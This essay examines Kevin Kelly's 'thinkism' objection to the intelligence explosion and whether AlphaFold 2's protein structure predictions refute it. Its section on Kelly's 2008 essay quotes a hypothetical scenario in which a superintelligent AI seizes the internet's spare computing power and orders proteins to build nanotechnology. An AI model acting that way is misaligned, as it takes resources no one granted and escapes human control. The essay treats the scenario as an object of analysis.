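# AlphaFold 2 and Kevin Kelly's "thinkism" objection

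## Kelly's argument that intelligence cannot replace experiment

In 2008 the American writer Kevin Kelly gave the name "thinkism" to the belief, which he rejects, that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. The dispute is over whether a mind much smarter than any human could answer open scientific questions from what people already know, or whether it would have to run experiments and wait for the results, as human scientists do. AlphaFold 2 bears on this dispute because in 2020 it predicted the shapes of proteins by computation on existing data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has cited it against arguments like Kelly's, though without naming him.

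Kelly was the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine (Cooperman 2023, *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind*), and he writes a blog called The Technium. His target was the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and machine intelligence quickly passes far beyond the human level. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. Later writers often call it "the Singularity" (MIRI, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*), as Kelly does. Many who expect an intelligence explosion also expect a burst of technology to follow within days or years, and Kelly's thinkism argument is about this second step.

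### Three problems under one name

Both AlphaFold 2 and the scenario that Kelly set out to reject involve proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and their order is the protein's sequence. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do, such as carry oxygen or cut up other molecules.

People use "the protein folding problem" for at least three different things. Structure prediction is predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence. The folding mechanism is the physical process by which the chain reaches that shape, and a program can predict the shape correctly without explaining this process. Protein design is finding a sequence that will fold into a wanted shape or do a wanted job. Nautilus' *Unleashing the Power of Synthetic Proteins* describes how designers start with a new structure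 that would serve some purpose and work backwards to sequences that might fold into it.

Protein design is hard because a chain of amino acids can take up an astronomical number of shapes, as Argonne National Laboratory explains in an account of design work on its supercomputer Mira. Even for short chains, the designers had Mira model millions of shapes. Still, people designed proteins without the help of a superintelligence. Scientific American's *Artificial Proteins Never Seen in the Natural World* reports that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design had built a few hundred small, simple proteins, unlike any found in a living organism, by the time vaccine researchers came to it with a coronavirus problem. Computational protein design is a separate achievement from structure prediction, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to both, as Wolfram (2025) notes.

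### The 2008 essay

Kelly posted *Thinkism* on The Technium on 29 September 2008. He asks the reader to suppose that a smarter-than-human AI appears on the web on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hopes to live long enough for the Singularity to save him from death. Kelly says "not much" would happen the next day. People who expect more, he thinks, suffer from "a confusion between intelligence and work". He makes most of his argument in two paragraphs, which combine three claims without distinguishing them. The claims are worth separating because evidence against one may not refute the others.

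Kelly argues that the data needed to solve many problems do not yet exist, and that only experiments can supply them. "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data," he writes. In his view, no intelligence could figure out how the human body works by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. Thinking alone also could not discover how cells age or how they lose their telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Kelly adds that an AI could not get fusion working within a day by thinking about past nuclear fission experiments, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

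These examples vary widely in strength. The collider is a good one, because until someone builds it there may be no record anywhere of what particles do at the energies it reaches. Fusion is a poor one. Fission splits heavy nuclei and fusion joins light ones, so fission experiments are an odd place to look, and physicists can study decades of fusion experiments instead. Ageing is the most interesting example, because biologists have published an enormous amount about it and nobody knows how much of the answer a capable reader could already piece together. Kelly asserts in *Thinkism* that "we don't have enough proper data" on death, but he offers no argument for this. It is hard to see what the argument would be, since people tend to learn how much a body of data contains only when somebody finds a way to extract it.

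The time claim is that intelligence cannot speed up many experiments, above all those on living things. Kelly's example is the metabolism of a cell. Experiments on organisms take years, months or at least days. This matters only where the data claim also holds, since nobody has to wait for an experiment whose answer is already available. But if an inquiry needs *n* rounds of experiment, each designed in the light of the one before and each lasting a time *t*, it takes at least *n* × *t*, even if the thinking in between takes no time. With a three-year study of lifespan in mice, ten rounds take at least thirty years and three rounds take at least nine.

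Kelly has a decent case that *t* is hard to reduce. He says much less about *n*, which one would expect a better mind to reduce by choosing more informative experiments and running many of them side by side. He does write that immortality will require "many generations of experiments on living organisms", but he gives no support for this estimate of *n*. Michael Anissimov challenged him on this point in a reply, *Think Twice* (2013).

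Kelly anticipates the obvious way around both claims, which is to simulate the cell and run the experiments inside the simulation at computer speed. He accepts that people will someday simulate a cell and speed the simulation up many times over. He replies with the testing claim, that the "testing, vetting and proving" of such models must itself take place in calendar time, at the pace of whatever they model.

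This seems right as far as it goes, since a model is a guess until someone compares it with a real cell. But Kelly doesn't say how often researchers must make that comparison. If they must check every new answer against a living cell, the simulation saves them little time. If they can check the model on a fair sample of cases and then trust it on similar ones, they spend most of the calendar time on the initial checks and get quick answers after that. A commenter on Kelly's Substack reissue of *Thinkism* made the related objection that once a significant portion of reality is in the model, thinking consists of experimenting on the model.

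Kelly sees nothing in the universe or in human minds that would prevent a machine as smart as a person, and he thinks a smarter one is probable. In 2008 he expected it to emerge from Google, quite possibly before 2045. He has "no doubt" that such a machine could accelerate science, and he thinks it would ask questions that no human would ask. But he denies that it would make discoveries instantly, in "the minute, hour, day or year" after it appears.

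Kelly's argument only partly supports his advice that readers can relax because they need not worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes. Even if a superintelligence would not transform the world within a year, it might do so within a lifetime. To rule that out, he would need to show that the necessary experiments would take decades even if a much better mind chose them, and he offers only an estimate about immortality that he does not support.

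### The scenario Kelly rejects

Kelly quotes his opponents' account of the first few days before he argues against it. In that account, the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, solves protein folding for artificial proteins within hours, and emails orders to laboratories that synthesise protein chains. Two days later, it receives by courier a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced nanotechnology.

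Kelly links the passage to "Why Work Toward the Singularity", an essay on the website of the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He uses the label "thinkism" for the essay's remark that even humans could probably solve the difficulties in question if they had hundreds of years to think. LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper*, a draft outline with a reading list, includes the essay among Yudkowsky's writings. Yudkowsky, who later did the most to bring AlphaFold 2 into arguments of this sort, therefore very likely wrote the scenario Kelly mocked in 2008.

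The folding step in the scenario is protein design. The AI needs new sequences that will do a job it has chosen, not the shapes of proteins found in nature. The job is demanding because several different proteins have to come together in a mixture and form a working machine that responds to sound. Structure prediction would help, because a designer wants to know how a candidate sequence will fold before ordering it, but knowing the correct shape of every protein in the human body would not give the AI a design for the device.

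Kelly does not single out protein folding as the impossible step, and he never mentions proteins again after quoting the scenario. His general complaint is that the story treats problems as solvable by thinking hard enough, and his examples of problems that thinking alone cannot solve are ageing, cancer, fusion and particle physics. If his argument applies to any particular step, it is probably the last, where the AI sends one set of orders, mixes what arrives and gets a working device. The scenario allows time for delivery but not for a failed batch or a second order, whereas Kelly writes that without experiments, prototypes and failures "an intelligence can have thoughts but not results".

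Other critics doubted the folding step, which is a different objection from Kelly's. In a passage that appears in *Contra EY*, Yudkowsky recalls unnamed people asking how anyone could know that even a superintelligence would solve protein folding, and says that people ask this less since AlphaFold 2.

### The 2017 essay and an undated post

Kelly, who in 2008 had been answering people who hoped the Singularity would make them immortal, returned to the subject in 2017 to answer people who feared that AI would wipe out humanity. He named Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates among them. *Wired* published the essay on 25 April 2017, and it appeared on his blog two days later as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). A reprint is titled *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017).

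Kelly lists five assumptions behind the fear and says that none has evidence behind it: that AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate, that it will become a general-purpose intelligence like our own, that human intelligence can exist in silicon, that intelligence can expand without limit, and that an exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems. He answers the first two by arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing, and that no mind, human or artificial, is truly general. This is hard to reconcile with his willingness in 2008 to bet on who would build the smarter-than-human machine. He answers the third and fourth by arguing that the cost of imitating human thought in another material will limit how far anyone gets, and that no dimension of intelligence is infinite.

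The fifth assumption is thinkism again, and Kelly's case against it does not depend on the other four. Even if a superintelligence of any size existed, one could still ask what it could get done by thinking alone. This time he defines thinkism as the fallacy that only a lack of intelligence holds back future progress. He repeats the examples of ageing, fusion and the collider almost word for word but omits the protein scenario.

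*The Myth of a Superhuman AI* mostly adds an argument about simulation. Kelly gives two reasons why simulation cannot deliver instant progress. The first is his earlier claim about testing. The second is that a model runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, so a simulation of every molecule in every cell of a human body would run slower than the body does. He allows that a simplified model can help researchers narrow down the most promising paths, but insists that "everything real makes a difference to some extent".

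The weak point in Kelly's argument is the phrase "to some extent". A weather forecast leaves out nearly every fact about nearly every molecule of air and is still useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Whether an omission does any harm depends on the question the model is meant to answer, and a model built for one question can leave out almost everything else. Kelly's objection applies to testing a cure for death on a complete simulated human, but it is much less clear that it applies to a model built for a narrow task.

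Kelly also applies the argument to the intelligence explosion. He writes that thinking alone cannot invent a smarter mind, which will also take experiments, data, and trial and error. It is fair to extend the data claim to this case, but the time claim applies less easily because experiments on a program run at the speed of computers. Although training a large model can take months, cell metabolism does not limit the pace. Kelly ends by saying that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is greater than zero.

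*The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter, undated post on The Technium, gives Kelly's plainest definition of thinkism, "the fallacy that problems can be solved by greater intelligence alone". It makes the data and time claims but doesn't mention the collider or discuss simulation. Kelly argues instead that people overrate IQ. He writes that the most innovative scientists are often not the cleverest, and that sometimes the winner is whoever keeps repeating the experiment until it works. He predicts that intelligence will soon be a commodity anyone can buy in bulk, and that humans will supply the imagination, perseverance and intuition it lacks.

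This makes the essay friendlier but weakens its argument. Data that do not exist are an obstacle to any mind, but the need for perseverance is an obstacle only to a mind that gives up, and Kelly gives no reason to think a machine would. The objection in his two longer essays, about data, time and testing, is the one that deserves an answer.

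## What AlphaFold 2 achieved and the experiments it learned from

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaFold 2 to predict protein structures, one of the three problems called protein folding. Laboratories normally determine a protein's structure by experiment, often by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) write in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, DeepMind's own paper on the system, that a single structure can take months to years. Once AlphaFold 2 has the related sequences it needs, it takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids. A computation can therefore often replace a slow experiment for this one problem. How much that counts against Kelly depends partly on how many earlier experiments went into the computation.

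### From a sequence to a structure

The user supplies a protein's sequence, and the software searches large databases for related ones, mostly versions of the same protein in other organisms. It lines these up in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one row per sequence and one column per position along the chain. If laboratories have solved the structures of some related proteins, AlphaFold 2 can use a few of them as templates, but these are optional.

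The alignment helps because evolution leaves traces of a protein's shape. If two amino acids sit far apart along the chain but press against each other in the folded protein, a mutation that enlarges one may damage the protein unless another mutation shrinks the other. Over many generations, their columns in the table therefore tend to change together. According to Lee and Porter (2026), in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, about 98% of such linked pairs are close in space.

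Biologists knew about this signal long before DeepMind used it. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) describe years of disappointing attempts to extract it. The early methods examined two columns at a time, so they could not tell direct contacts from indirect links. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may change together without touching. From about 2010, researchers got much better results by fitting all the pairs at once, and by 2017 neural networks could turn the contacts into estimated distances.

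AlphaFold 2 uses the same signal much more thoroughly. It works on two tables, the alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. The main part of the network, which DeepMind calls the Evoformer, has 48 blocks, and each block updates both tables. Columns that change together in the alignment alter the entries in the pair table. The pair table then influences which parts of the alignment the network gives weight to in the next block.

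The pair table also has to describe a shape that could exist in three dimensions. For any positions *i*, *j* and *k*, the distances must satisfy *d*(*i*, *j*) ≤ *d*(*i*, *k*) + *d*(*k*, *j*). If position 10 is close to position 50, and 50 is close to 90, then 10 and 90 cannot be far apart. Each block adjusts the entry for a pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to, which pushes the table towards a consistent shape. DeepMind's engineers built this geometry into the design, so the network did not have to learn everything from examples.

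The structure module then turns the tables into coordinates. It treats every amino acid as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and all the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way. Over several rounds, the module moves and rotates them into place and works out the angles of the side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another. It lets the chain come apart while it does this, because otherwise moving one stretch would drag the rest along. The whole network then runs again on its own output several times.

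Jumper and colleagues examined how the predicted structure changed as it passed through the network. For some proteins, the network found the final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a small and difficult protein from the coronavirus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging parts of the structure through nearly all of its blocks. At the end, a conventional program that calculates forces between atoms removes impossible bond geometry, but this does not make the prediction more accurate on the usual measures.

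AlphaFold 2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted distances around it will match an experimental structure. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the correlation between confidence and true accuracy was 0.76. The score is relevant to Kelly's claim about testing because a reliable score would let researchers reserve laboratory checks for doubtful predictions. It is fairly reliable on ordinary proteins, but much less so on some of the unusual ones discussed below.

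### The blind test

CASP began in 1994, after biologists suspected that predictors had already known some of the structures they were celebrated for predicting. The organisers collect sequences from laboratories that have solved a structure but not released it, or expect to solve one soon. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* says that predictors get three weeks for each sequence and that the targets are harder on average than a randomly chosen new structure. Independent assessors then score the entries without knowing who submitted them, and in 2020 they knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427.

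The main score, GDT, compares the position of one reference carbon atom in each amino acid with its position in the experimental structure. If *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₄ and *P*₈ are the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), then:

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

A model with 75% of its atoms within 1 ångström, 95% within 2 and all of them within 4 would score 92.5. Lupas and colleagues, who were on the assessment team, describe a model that scores about 20 as largely random and one that scores about 50 as right in overall shape. Above 80, the details are increasingly correct.

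AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 was 92.4, and it made the best prediction on 88 of the 97 targets. On the hardest targets, proteins with no recognisable relative of known structure, its median score was 87. Its median error in backbone position, excluding the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best group. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold 2's typical error was less than the width of one atom, while the next-best group's was about the width of two.

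The lead was so large that, as Lupas and colleagues recall, Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said group 427 was either close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated. Lupas and colleagues proposed a test that nobody could cheat on, using a receptor from a heat-loving microbe. They had X-ray data for the receptor but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure. X-ray detectors record the brightness of the scattered rays but not their phase (the relative timing of the waves), which is needed to determine the structure. An approximate model of the protein can supply the missing phases if it is accurate enough.

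AlphaFold 2's model was close enough for the laboratory to solve the structure readily. Models from other groups had the right general shape but too many local errors to work. The receptor was one of four structures that laboratories could not solve until they combined their own data with AlphaFold 2's models. I find these cases more persuasive than the scores because no solved structure existed for the predictors to have seen. They also don't fit a simple contest between thinking and experiment, since neither the model nor the data would have been enough on its own.

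CASP14 was a small test, but AlphaFold 2 was also accurate on other proteins. Jumper and colleagues found a median full-chain backbone error of 1.46 ångströms among 3,144 newer protein chains with no close match in the training data.

Later models have improved little on AlphaFold 2's accuracy for single proteins. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report almost no further gain on them in the 2024 round, probably because the predictions already agree with experiments about as well as experimental error allows. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, was only modestly more accurate on single proteins. Accuracy has improved more since 2020 on complexes of several proteins, with a sharp rise in the 2022 round. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph reported in August 2026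 that AlphaFold had largely accomplished the task it was built for.

### The experiments behind the model

AlphaFold 2 learned from experimental structures, protein sequences and its own earlier predictions. The structures came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which held about 170,000 of them around the time of CASP14. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) describes the achievement as built on decades of experimental work. During training, the network predicted structures from the archive and adjusted its internal numbers to reduce the distance between the predicted and experimental positions of the atoms. It did this for around 10 million examples, many of them repeats.

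Biologists had determined these structures for purposes other than training a neural network. If one structure costs between $100,000 and $300,000, replacing all 170,000 would cost between $17 billion and $51 billion. By comparison, a main training run took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips.

This estimate is only illustrative. The price per structure is an assumption, and a single average hides the difference between a protein that crystallises at the first attempt and one that takes a laboratory a decade. The estimate leaves out the cost of the sequences, but it also counts some proteins more than once, because many entries in the archive show the same protein. Jumper and colleagues count around 100,000 unique proteins, which would lower the range to $10 billion to $30 billion. They also trained only on structures released by 30 April 2018, when the archive was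 smaller.

AlphaFold 2 may not have needed most of this data. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2025) cites research in which the same kind of network did nearly as well with 10,000 training structures as with more than 100,000. At the same assumed prices, 10,000 structures would cost $1 billion to $3 billion. That is still a lot of experimental work, but the result suggests that a good method can succeed with much less data than the field had. Kelly's claim about data gives no way to estimate in advance how much a method would need.

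AlphaFold 2 used far more protein sequences than structures. One of the databases it searches contains about 2.2 billion sequences, many of them from bulk sequencing of organisms in soil and seawater. Sequences are also experimental data, but they are much cheaper to collect than structures. When DeepMind removed this database and a similar one, the average score on the CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

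AlphaFold 2 learned partly from its own predictions. DeepMind used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences and kept the high-confidence ones. It then trained the network again from scratch, drawing three-quarters of the examples from these predictions and a quarter from the PDB. Accuracy improved considerably without any new laboratory structures. This doesn't seem to be an exception to Kelly's argument, because the early version had learned from the PDB and the sequences came from living things. The procedure got more out of existing experiments, and it is hard to see how it could have started without them.

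AlphaFold 2 nevertheless went far beyond the structures in the archive. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and describes running AlphaFold 2 on nearly all the rest.

### Where prediction weakens

AlphaFold 2's predictions get worse where data are scarce, as we would expect if its success depended heavily on the data. For example, accuracy drops substantially when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 related sequences, while going beyond about 100 helps very little.

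Some newer models use a language model trained on protein sequences instead of searching for related proteins. The research organisation Biohub released one, ESMFold2, whose language model was trained on about 2.8 billion sequences (Biohub, 2026). Such models use the evolutionary data during training rather than looking it up for each prediction, but they need at least as much of it.

RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into complicated shapes, shows what happens when deep learning has few structures to learn from. At the 2024 CASP, deep learning did no better on RNA than older methods, and both did very badly when no related structure was available. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is the shortage of RNA structures. The PDB released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. They acknowledge that RNA structure may also be inherently harder to predict.

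Fold-switching proteins, perhaps 4–5% of all proteins, are a sharper test. They change from one shape to a very different one in response to conditions in the cell. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues tested AlphaFold on 92 of these proteins whose two shapes were both probably in the training data. They generated more than 280,000 predictions with several versions of AlphaFold and found both shapes for only 32 of the proteins. AlphaFold 3 on its own predicted both shapes for 7. For seven other proteins, the second shape became known only after training, and the methods predicted it for one of them.

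Some of this failure is unsurprising because DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to predict the single structure most likely to appear in the PDB. More worryingly, even its successes may have come from memorizing its training data. Schafer and Porter tested this on eight fold-switching proteins with CFold, a version of the same network that other researchers had trained without most of the alternative shapes. AlphaFold 2 gets both shapes right for seven of the eight, but CFold found only one alternative shape that was missing from its training data.

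CFold was also trained on fewer structures, a little over 50,000, which might explain its poor results. Schafer and Porter reply that 10,000 structures are nearly enough for this kind of network. I don't think that settles it, since 10,000 might be enough for typical proteins but too few for rare ones. CFold does predict 57% of alternative shapes in a broader set of proteins, where the changes are mostly small or moderate. Memorization seems to matter most when a protein changes shape drastically.

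AlphaFold 2 predicts the effects of single mutations poorly for a different reason. Changing one amino acid alters one letter in one row of the alignment, so the network receives almost the same input as before, even if the change would distort the real protein. Newer models still have this problem. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares measured distortions with those predicted by AlphaFold 3 and the more recent Boltz-2. Both models had limited accuracy, especially for the mutations that disturb a structure most.

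A study of variant sequences from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute supports the same conclusion. RPI (2026) announced in July that its biologist George Makhatadze had found that AlphaFold 2 and a similar program, RoseTTAFold2, gave physically implausible structures for such sequences. Every program in the study also gave confidence scores that were too high. Programs built on protein language models made fewer impossible predictions, but both types did badly with amino acids that can gain or lose a proton depending on their surroundings. The announcement describes the impossible results as routine, but it quotes Makhatadze as saying that AlphaFold makes mistakes "occasionally". Those words suggest very different error rates, and "occasionally" fits better with AlphaFold 2's record on natural proteins.

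Makhatadze recommends checking predictions with physics-based simulations. This is a version of Kelly's claim about testing, except that the first check is another computation.

### Physics or evolutionary patterns

These failures raise the question of what AlphaFold 2 learned. A protein chain tends to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy, which is roughly the most stable one. A program that had learned to calculate this could predict the shape of a sequence unlike anything in nature, whereas one that had learned only evolutionary patterns would be much less reliable outside natural proteins and their relatives.

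*AI for Biologists* (2026) argues that large biological models capture statistical patterns but not the mechanisms behind them. Its example is a protein language model that predicts which amino acids touch without representing the forces that drive folding.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Roney and Ovchinnikov's *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022). They gave AlphaFold 2 a sequence with no alignment and a candidate structure that might be good or bad. They first removed anything from the candidate that would reveal its own sequence, then checked whether a score based on AlphaFold 2's confidence was higher for better candidates.

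Across 133 proteins with thousands of candidate structures each, AlphaFold 2's score had an average rank correlation of 0.925 with true quality, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Rosetta, a long-established program with a hand-designed energy function, reached 0.760. AlphaFold 2 also beat every method entered in the equivalent contest at CASP14. The proteins in that contest were newer than its training data, so it could not have memorized their structures.

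AlphaFold 2 could identify a good structure when given one, but its own predictions for the 133 proteins were poor when it had neither an alignment nor a candidate. Roney and Ovchinnikov infer that it has learned something like an energy function and uses the alignment mainly to search. In their account, the evolutionary evidence in the alignment leads the network to roughly the right region of possible shapes, where it can refine the structure. This would explain why extra sequences stop helping once there are enough to find that region.

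They use "energy" to mean a score that is best near the true structure, and do not claim that it equals physical energy. The two differ for fold-switching proteins, which have two real shapes. A measure of physical energy should favour the more stable shape, but Chakravarty and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2 predicted that shape with better accuracy and higher confidence only half the time, no better than chance.

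The two findings are compatible. Telling a well-formed protein from a badly formed one is easier than choosing between two well-formed shapes of the same protein, and AlphaFold 2 may have learned enough about how proteins fit together for the first task but not the second. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) also suggests that the network contains more than a table of remembered structures. Disturbing its 93 million learned numbers produced variations in shape that partly matched how ubiquitin, a small and much-studied protein, flexes in physical simulations. But a partial match on such a familiar protein is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones, and the poor results on mutations and second folds are a reason to expect worse matches for those.

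## Does AlphaFold 2 refute the argument?

AlphaFold 2 can compute in minutes what a laboratory might take years to measure, which makes it look like a counterexample to Kelly. The reply to Kelly needs three premises:

1. If Kelly's reasoning is sound, computation on existing data should not solve a problem like structure prediction.
2. AlphaFold 2 solved structure prediction by computation on existing data.
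3. Structure prediction is representative of the scientific problems that matter.

AlphaFold 2 does not contradict Kelly if his reasoning never ruled out such a success. If structure prediction is an unusual problem, he can accept AlphaFold 2 as an exception and keep his view of ageing and cancer.

### Yudkowsky's versions of the reply

Yudkowsky has cited AlphaFold 2 as a rebuttal at least twice, both times against people other than Kelly. In 2021 he answered the people who had once asked how he knew that protein folding was solvable, a doubt Kelly had not raised. He said AlphaFold 2 had solved it at a level far below superintelligence.

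In a later, more ambitious version, Yudkowsky told a sceptic about AI-designed nanotechnology that the sceptic's "style of thought" would have led someone in 2008 to conclude that even a superintelligence was very unlikely to solve protein folding. He added that structure prediction had then seemed to him the least likely step on the way to nanotechnology, so he had claimed only that a superintelligence could handle special proteins, chosen because they fold predictably. Natural proteins looked harder because many weak forces nearly balance in them and the chain may pass through fragile intermediate shapes. Yet a program well short of general intelligence learned to predict the structures of natural proteins. Yudkowsky argues that if the sceptics' reasoning failed on this harder task, we should not trust it when applied to the specially chosen proteins.

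This depends on which task is harder. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on a protein's relatives in the sequence databases, which natural proteins usually have and newly invented ones don't. Natural proteins were therefore easier for it in a way that someone thinking only about the physics would have missed. Yudkowsky still has a point about choice, because a designer can discard any sequence that looks hard to predict, while a biologist has to work with the protein the organism makes.

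### What Kelly's reasoning ruled out

Kelly's claim about data covers only problems whose data do not yet exist, so he could accept AlphaFold 2, which learned from a large public archive, without changing his mind. He predicted something like it in his 2017 essay on The Technium, where he expects people to invent narrow new kinds of machine thinking for specific jobs and combine some of them with human minds to solve problems that people cannot solve alone. In *Speculations on the Future of the Scientific Method*, he also expects pattern-seeking tools to become part of how scientists treat all data.

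But Kelly also wrote that no intelligence could figure out how the human body works from the existing literature. Someone who believed that in 2008 would probably have bet against a computer matching protein structures determined in the laboratory within twelve years. Kelly gives no way to tell in advance whether the existing data are enough, so it is hard to say whether he should have made the same bet.

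Kelly's defenders could say after every success that the existing data must have been sufficient. No success could then refute his argument, but the argument would give no reason to think that the data on ageing are insufficient. They could instead say that existing data are rarely enough to solve important problems in biology. That would support Kelly's conclusions about ageing and cancer, but AlphaFold 2 is some evidence against it.

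Kelly does not mention AlphaFold in two long interviews since 2020. In Noahpinion's *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*, from 2023, he says that AI has reproduced perception and pattern matching, two of perhaps a dozen modes of human thinking. He would presumably put AlphaFold 2 under pattern matching. Leyden reports in *Kevin Kelly points a new way forward into the Age of AI* that Kelly still rejected the Singularity in 2025. Kelly guessed that a technology not yet demonstrated in a laboratory probably won't be widespread in 25 years, and that AI might speed this up "a little bit". This forecast concerns adoption, which could be slow even if discovery were fast.

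### How much one success should count

An invented example shows how far AlphaFold 2 should move someone who believes the bolder version of Kelly's view, that existing data are rarely enough. Suppose a reader starts out 80% confident in it. She thinks a success like AlphaFold 2 had a 20% chance of happening if the view is true and a 60% chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall to:

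(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.28 ≈ 57%

That is a large drop for a single case, though she should still think Kelly is more likely right than wrong.

The calculation assumes that she chose protein structure as a test before she knew the result. If somebody instead looked over all of science afterwards and picked this problem because it suited computation, a success was much more likely even if Kelly is right. If she raises that chance from 20% to 50%, her confidence that he is right falls only to 0.40 / 0.52, or about 77%. The selection should probably also raise the chance of success if he is wrong a little, but even if that chance were 70%, her confidence would be 74%.

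The truth seems to lie between these cases. Yudkowsky had put protein folding into his scenario by 2008, so he didn't choose the example after it had succeeded. But he had predicted that a superintelligence would design special proteins, whereas AlphaFold 2, a narrow program, predicted the structures of natural ones.

DeepMind also had good reason to pick a problem that suited its methods. Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* recommends working on problems where evaluation is objective, rapid and scalable. Structure prediction had a large public archive to learn from and a blind test to score the answers. Choosing problems this way helps a laboratory get results, but the chosen problems are a biased sample of science.

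Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a similar complaint about the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines. Chalmers supported this idea by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

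### Natural proteins and designed ones

One objection from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, is that AlphaFold 2 solved only an easy part of the problem. In standard simplified models, predicting how an arbitrary chain folds is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every possible chain would also yield fast methods for many other problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such methods exist.

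Living things don't contain arbitrary chains, however. Over billions of years, evolution has removed sequences that fold badly, and the remaining ones fall into a few thousand families of shapes. According to the objection, AlphaFold 2 fills gaps in this small and orderly set, and we can learn nothing about proteins in general from its success.

The set of natural proteins is certainly small. The biochemist David Baker says in the Institute for Protein Design's *ProteinMPNN excels at creating new proteins* (2022) that they make up "far less than one percent of what is possible". The objection also helps Kelly in a way, because evolution's long search was a kind of experiment on living organisms that ran at their pace. AlphaFold 2 got its answers quickly in part because that experiment had already happened.

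Still, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. A chain that takes practically forever to settle into a stable shape is useless to cells and engineers alike. The objection goes too far if it implies that prediction must fail for every protein outside the natural set, because designers have found plenty of new sequences that fold readily.

More importantly, Yudkowsky concedes that AlphaFold 2 can't design proteins. When a commenter pointed out that it relies on related sequences and so isn't good enough for inventing proteins from scratch, he agreed that it had not solved the full problem. Nobody can give it a chemical function and get back a protein that performs it in a wet environment full of other molecules. The scenario Kelly mocked in 2008 depends on being able to do this.

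Researchers have since made a lot of progress on protein design with other programs. The Institute for Protein Design first generates a new shape, then uses ProteinMPNN to find candidate sequences for it. It can then use a structure predictor such as AlphaFold 2 to reject sequences that look unlikely to fold into that shape.

A later program, RFpeptides, designs small ring-shaped molecules that attach to disease-related proteins. The Institute for Protein Design says it needs only the target's structure or sequence, whereas older methods often required screening vast libraries of candidates. In 2025 the institute announced custom proteins that bind to disordered proteins, which have no fixed shape, and systems of designed proteins that work together. Of these results, those systems are the closest to the 2008 scenario, though they are a long way from a device that builds more advanced nanotechnology.

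Designers still need a laboratory to make and test candidates, but it can test a whole batch side by side in one round. If one candidate in ten works, a batch of fifty has a better than 99% chance of containing at least one success. Better software therefore reduces the number of rounds of experiment, though it doesn't make each round faster.

A machine with many parts is harder to get right in one round. If it needs ten different proteins and each has a 90% chance of working, all ten work only about 35% of the time if the failures are independent. An AI could order several versions of each part, but somebody would have to sort the good ones from the bad before assembling them, and the scenario leaves no time for that. So progress in design makes the folding step look much more plausible than it did in 2008, but it adds much less to the plausibility of getting a working device from a single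 order.

### Whether a smarter mind needs less data

Years before AlphaFold 2, Michael Anissimov gave a different answer to Kelly in *Think Twice*, arguing that the more intelligent an agent is, the less information it needs to reach a conclusion. A higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to find out. If so, the data could be sufficient for a superintelligence even if Kelly is right that they are insufficient for us.

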